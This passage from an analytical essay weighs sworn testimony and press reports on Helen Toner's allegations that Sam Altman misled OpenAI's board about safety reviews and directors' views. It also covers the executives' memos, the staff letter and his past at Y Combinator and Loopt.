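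Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval. There is good evidence that the test happened. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote that it took place in 2022 as part of a new version of Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft at first denied it, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Altman's part in the test is unclear. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it, while the other summary of Hagey's excerpt says only that he failed to tell the board. If he learned of the test late, the second description is fairer to him.

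Even so, the board needed to know. Directors who hear that a review group approved some features, but not that the company's largest partner bypassed it, will think the process works better than it does. Toner described this difficulty, which an omission can cause as easily as a false statement. She testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, a broader charge than the one she made on the podcast.

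Mira Murati testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. thezvi, drawing on Hagey's reporting, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying the model had been cleared.

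If Murati's testimony is right, Altman misdescribed the same safety process to her when she was the company's chief technology officer. That makes Toner's allegation more believable but does not prove it, because Murati was not a director and her testimony does not show that Altman gave the board inaccurate information.

Local News Matters' report on Toner's deposition says Altman told "the board" that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. If that means the directors, it would be another direct example. But the sentence is a reporter's paraphrase and comes straight after a mention of the deployment safety board, so it isn't clear which board he told. Questioning an expert witness the next day, Molo said only that Altman had falsely told "others" that no review was required. The full deposition might clarify which board it was.

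OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the month of the firing, so that episode may have confirmed the directors' distrust but can't have helped create it over the preceding years. The public evidence for "multiple occasions" is therefore weaker than the number of stories suggests. It consists of one reported misstatement to the directors about the GPT-4 enhancements, one omission about India, and a statement about GPT-4 Turbo that may have reached only executives.

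The expert, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him an estimated $300,000 to $375,000, and his opinion rested on facts that Molo asked him to assume. But the point doesn't depend much on his neutrality. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, considers the decision to skip the review "not crazy" and objects to the alleged lie about the lawyers. If the model was safe, the missing check did no harm that time, but the directors would still have no reliable way to know when OpenAI had carried out its checks.

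## Altman's dealings with directors, executives and staff

### The effort to remove Toner

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner wrote with colleagues about how governments and AI companies can convince others that they mean what they say. The paper focuses on costly signals, which are promises or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political support if it backs down. For instance, a company that publicly commits to testing its models looks bad if it then skips the tests. According to CSET's summary, only one of the paper's three case studies is about private companies and their language models.

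In that case study, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card, a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, which they said researchers had received well. But they thought it had done less to convince others that the company cared about safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product, and they credited it with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have spurred. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* also highlighted their concern about a "race to the bottom" in AI safety.

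The same passage is slightly favorable to Altman on the ChatGPT launch. Toner and her co-authors accepted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview, and supposed that it had seen no need for fuller safety testing because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. Altman said something similar in Geneva seven months later.

Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. His complaint had some merit. Sutskever, who by then had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, also disliked Toner's paper. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 he called it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He said he and Altman had discussed whether she should leave the board, and that he had supported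 the idea at least once. So Altman did not need to invent support for removing her, because he already had some.

Toner accuses Altman of inventing support for removing her from the board. The New York Times reported that Altman called other directors and told them McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley, when they asked her, said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported more mildly that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. In 2024 the evaluation treated the matter as unresolved because Toner was the only named source.

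McCauley has since confirmed under oath that Altman misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Heath reproduces the deposition exchange in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In their courtroom notes for *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Field and Lopatto identify Sutskever as the director Altman told.

McCauley knows best what she said, but she did not hear Altman repeat it. If the notes are right, Sutskever did, but he told OpenAI's lawyer that he didn't remember the specifics of his discussion with Altman. Altman may also have heard a complaint from McCauley about the paper and made too much of it. Still, a false report could have helped Altman. A majority of the six directors was four, so if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted Toner to go, McCauley would have been the fourth, and Sutskever would have thought the matter was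 all but settled.

By Toner's account, Altman had tried to remove another director six months earlier. In her deposition, as Heath quotes it, she said he emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product, Poe, that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict became excessive only when someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. When Toner objected, Brockman said instead that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems. Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about this. Toner said she later learned that Altman had not tried to solve the problem and had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models.

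She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. That is her interpretation, and it is awkward to have a director whose business sells access to rivals' products. But the change of reasons makes her reading plausible, as does the ongoing dispute over new directors. The board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. He was entitled to that preference, but the board was deadlocked, so each seat mattered a good deal, and the paper gave him a respectable reason to ask for Toner's.

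While questioning Sutskever, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy hinted that Toner had a different motive. Eddy brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. After firing Altman, the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified that she had thought this "worth considering" among difficult options. All this may be a reason to discount her opinion of which company is more careful, but it has no bearing on whether McCauley wanted her to leave.

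### The two executives

Toner did not name the two executives who spoke to the directors in October 2023, but the New York Times had already reported that Murati and Sutskever had raised concerns. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false". Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision, and suggested that former directors were trying to shift the blame to her. Murati told OpenAI's staff that she had given feedback when individual directors asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it.

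Sutskever's deposition showed that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct and sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. This was the report he discussed at the trial, and on its first page he accused Altman of habitual lying and of setting his executives against one another. At the deposition, Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, and he answered, "Termination." He had not sent the memo to Altman because he thought that Altman, once aware of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner had given the same reason for the board's secrecy. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

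The denial by Sutskever's lawyer could be true in a narrow sense, because Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to collect screenshots. But they asked after he had discussed Altman with them. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision began partly when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns. Whoever spoke first, Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed and put the case in writing, which was more than answering questions. Toner's remark that the executives had since tried to minimise what they said seems fair in his case.

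The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests because much of it came from one person. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots were from Murati. He "fully believed" what she told him and did not check it with the others involved. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the deployment safety board, but he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when Eddy asked if he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

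The directors heard from both Sutskever and Murati, but much of the evidence they saw came from Murati. Forwarded screenshots can be genuine and still lack context, because whoever picks them decides what to leave out. Altman could have supplied the missing context, but Field and Lopatto noted from Toner's testimony that the board never let him or Brockman give their side. Some support for Sutskever's view did not come through Murati. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the memos described in The New Yorker's investigation include some by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Sutskever now has his own AI company too, but he testified that he held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, so damaging its chief executive could have cost him a lot of money.

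Murati's own testimony supports much of what Toner said about distrust. She was worried that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times. She also said he had created chaos, undermined her as technology chief and at times deceived her. She had complained long before October 2023. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes a document she wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. In it she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing churn, and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so she would not hear them from others. This supports her claim that he already knew her feedback, at least for the older complaints, though the GPT-4 Turbo episode came a year later.

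But Murati's testimony differs from Toner's account on whether Altman should have stayed. Toner said both executives had told the board that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI. Murati testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive, that her concerns were "completely management related", and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to the 2024 evaluation, one of the two women was not being candid, unless Toner had meant some other executive. But Murati may have spoken harshly of Altman in October and then decided in November, with the company in crisis, that losing him would be worse. Reuters reports that Sutskever testified he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time", which makes it hard to believe that she had never considered dismissal but does not show that she agreed with him.

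Toner was plainly exasperated with Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive. By Toner's account, Murati would not serve unless the directors found a way to legitimise their decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimised the decision herself by telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor.

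McCauley, whose video deposition the jury saw on 7 May 2026, described the executives' complaints as one of several "buckets of concerns", along with Altman's resistance to oversight and his lies. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and said that people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. In the part that Heath reproduces, a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had played a part in the firing:

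- Altman's delays over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the deployment safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements
- his silence about the GPT-4 test in India
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave
- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

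McCauley, a second director, has now sworn to three of Toner's four examples, including the statement about the enhancements, which had previously rested on journalists' accounts. Her testimony would be more convincing if she had volunteered the examples instead of answering "yes" to a lawyer's list, and she was defending a firing for which she had cast one of the four votes. On GPT-4 Turbo, she said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Together with the Sutskever memo, this suggests that Altman made the claim to Murati and that the board learned of it from her material. The GPT-4 Turbo example is therefore poor evidence for Toner's statement that he gave the directors themselves inaccurate information.

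### Why the staff wanted him back

More than 750 employees, about 95 per cent of the company, signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The letter is the best evidence OpenAI's defenders have against Toner, because its signatories, unlike the outside directors, worked for Altman.

In their open letter, OpenAI employees wrote mostly about the board. They called the directors incompetent, accused them of negotiating in bad faith and complained that, despite many requests for specific facts, the board had "never provided any written evidence". They praised OpenAI's models and its safety work, but did not praise Altman or say that he was honest. Someone who thought the dismissal was reckless could have signed the letter without having an opinion of his candour.

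At least two people signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return despite a low opinion of his conduct. Murati, whose name came first, had supplied most of the screenshots in the Sutskever memo. Earlier that morning she had texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. The staff could therefore fairly complain that they had not been shown the evidence, but the board was not alone in keeping it from them. Sutskever also signed, four days after he and the other three directors had signed Altman's dismissal. He said he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

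Toner put fear of the company's collapse first among the staff's motives, though she thought the choice between Altman's immediate return and the company's ruin was a false one. The eventual settlement matched neither option, since Altman came back without a board seat and accepted an inquiry, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. But the staff could not have known on the Monday that such a deal was available, and their threat to leave may have produced it. The danger was also real, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and each signature on their letter made the collapse they feared a little more likely.

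It is harder to say who persuaded the employees to sign their letter. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", but that is second-hand. Altman's texts with Murati are firmer evidence. He asked her whether it was time to send the board the letter, so he knew about it and had some say in its timing, as Field shows. The signatories suggested two new directors, Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. According to McCauley, Altman had already proposed Taylor for the board, and she recalled that Taylor may have raised concerns about how long he had known Altman. Toner testified that Altman had also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting him to return as a director, and dropped the idea when three directors objected. The staff may have had good reasons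 for suggesting both men, but the choices suited Altman.

Toner also damaged her own side with a remark about the company's survival. The signatories quoted the directors as having said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that Toner said this to the executive team, and more bluntly than his paraphrase. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but he "definitely" did not think it was true at that point. Marcus defends the remark by separating what the board wanted from what its charter might require in the worst case. The distinction is sound, but it was a lot to expect several hundred people to draw it when they had just been told their employer was expendable.

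The staff also had a financial reason to care. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages about $30 million for each of roughly 790 people, though the real distribution was surely very uneven. If Microsoft had paid, employees would have lost little money by leaving, which made the threat to leave easier to sign. This doesn't establish any one employee's motives, and Toner claimed only that money moved people "in some cases".

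The evidence for fear of retaliation is the weakest. Toner said that some employees had seen Altman punish critics, but she gave no example. The evaluation quotes a public statement by Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, that Altman had lied to him on various occasions and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others". This is more relevant to Altman's honesty than to retaliation. The evaluation also includes a guess that a reporter could find five frightened employees at almost any large company. Because 95 per cent of employees signed the letter, the few who refused were easy to spot, so some people probably signed out of caution, but nobody has shown how many.

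Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI through the crisis and later on its AGI readiness team, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice. She left after the company dissolved her team in late 2024. She was one witness, called by Musk's lawyers, and can't speak for 750 people, but her testimony shows that an employee could want OpenAI to survive and still have misgivings about the terms.

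### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner's claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman drew the most direct contradiction. She was relying on press reports. In November 2023 the Washington Post had cited three anonymous sources who said that the firm, which Altman ran until 2019, had asked him to leave. Sutskever had also written in his memo to the board that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap.

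Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, replied within days of the podcast. He said Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman that if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. He had already told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word. The evaluation therefore rated Toner's claim false and criticised her for missing a denial that a quick search would have found.

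In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), Farrow and Marantz wrote that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman. By their account, which drew on interviews with several founders and partners and on documents from the period, Graham afterwards told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. He also told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had not resisted leaving.

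Graham again denied that he had removed Altman over the partners' distrust, and gave a milder explanation of the remark about lying. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner told him some of the partners had disliked how Altman ran the firm. Altman had assured the founders of the opposite, so Graham replied that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that every president of the firm tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had also been wrong about this.

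The two versions overlap more than the argument over "fired" suggests. The partners may have been unhappy, and Graham and Livingston may have used the OpenAI job to settle the matter. The versions conflict on whether Altman could have stayed. Graham says he could have if he had given up running OpenAI, but that offer was empty if the partners' mistrust had already decided the matter. Graham's account carries a lot of weight because he was there and speaks under his own name. However, he also told The New Yorker that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", which is an odd remark if he merely asked Altman to choose.

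Graham may have a financial interest in Altman's reputation. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, reports from an unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI, worth over $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. He also observes that Graham has denied removing Altman but has never said that Altman is honest. It would have been safer for Toner to say that Y Combinator's leaders had pressed Altman to leave. She could not support the word "fired" in 2024, and later reporting has not proved it.

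Toner's claim about Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran before Y Combinator, comes from a Wall Street Journal report of December 2023. Unnamed people told the newspaper that a group of senior employees had twice urged the company's board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Toner repeated this almost word for word, but added "apparently" and called the group "the management team". The description resembles what OpenAI's executives said in 2023, but the sources were recalling events more than a decade old, at a time when Altman's dismissal was being widely reported. Loopt's directors heard the complaints directly and, with the support of investors at Sequoia, kept him until the company was sold in 2012.
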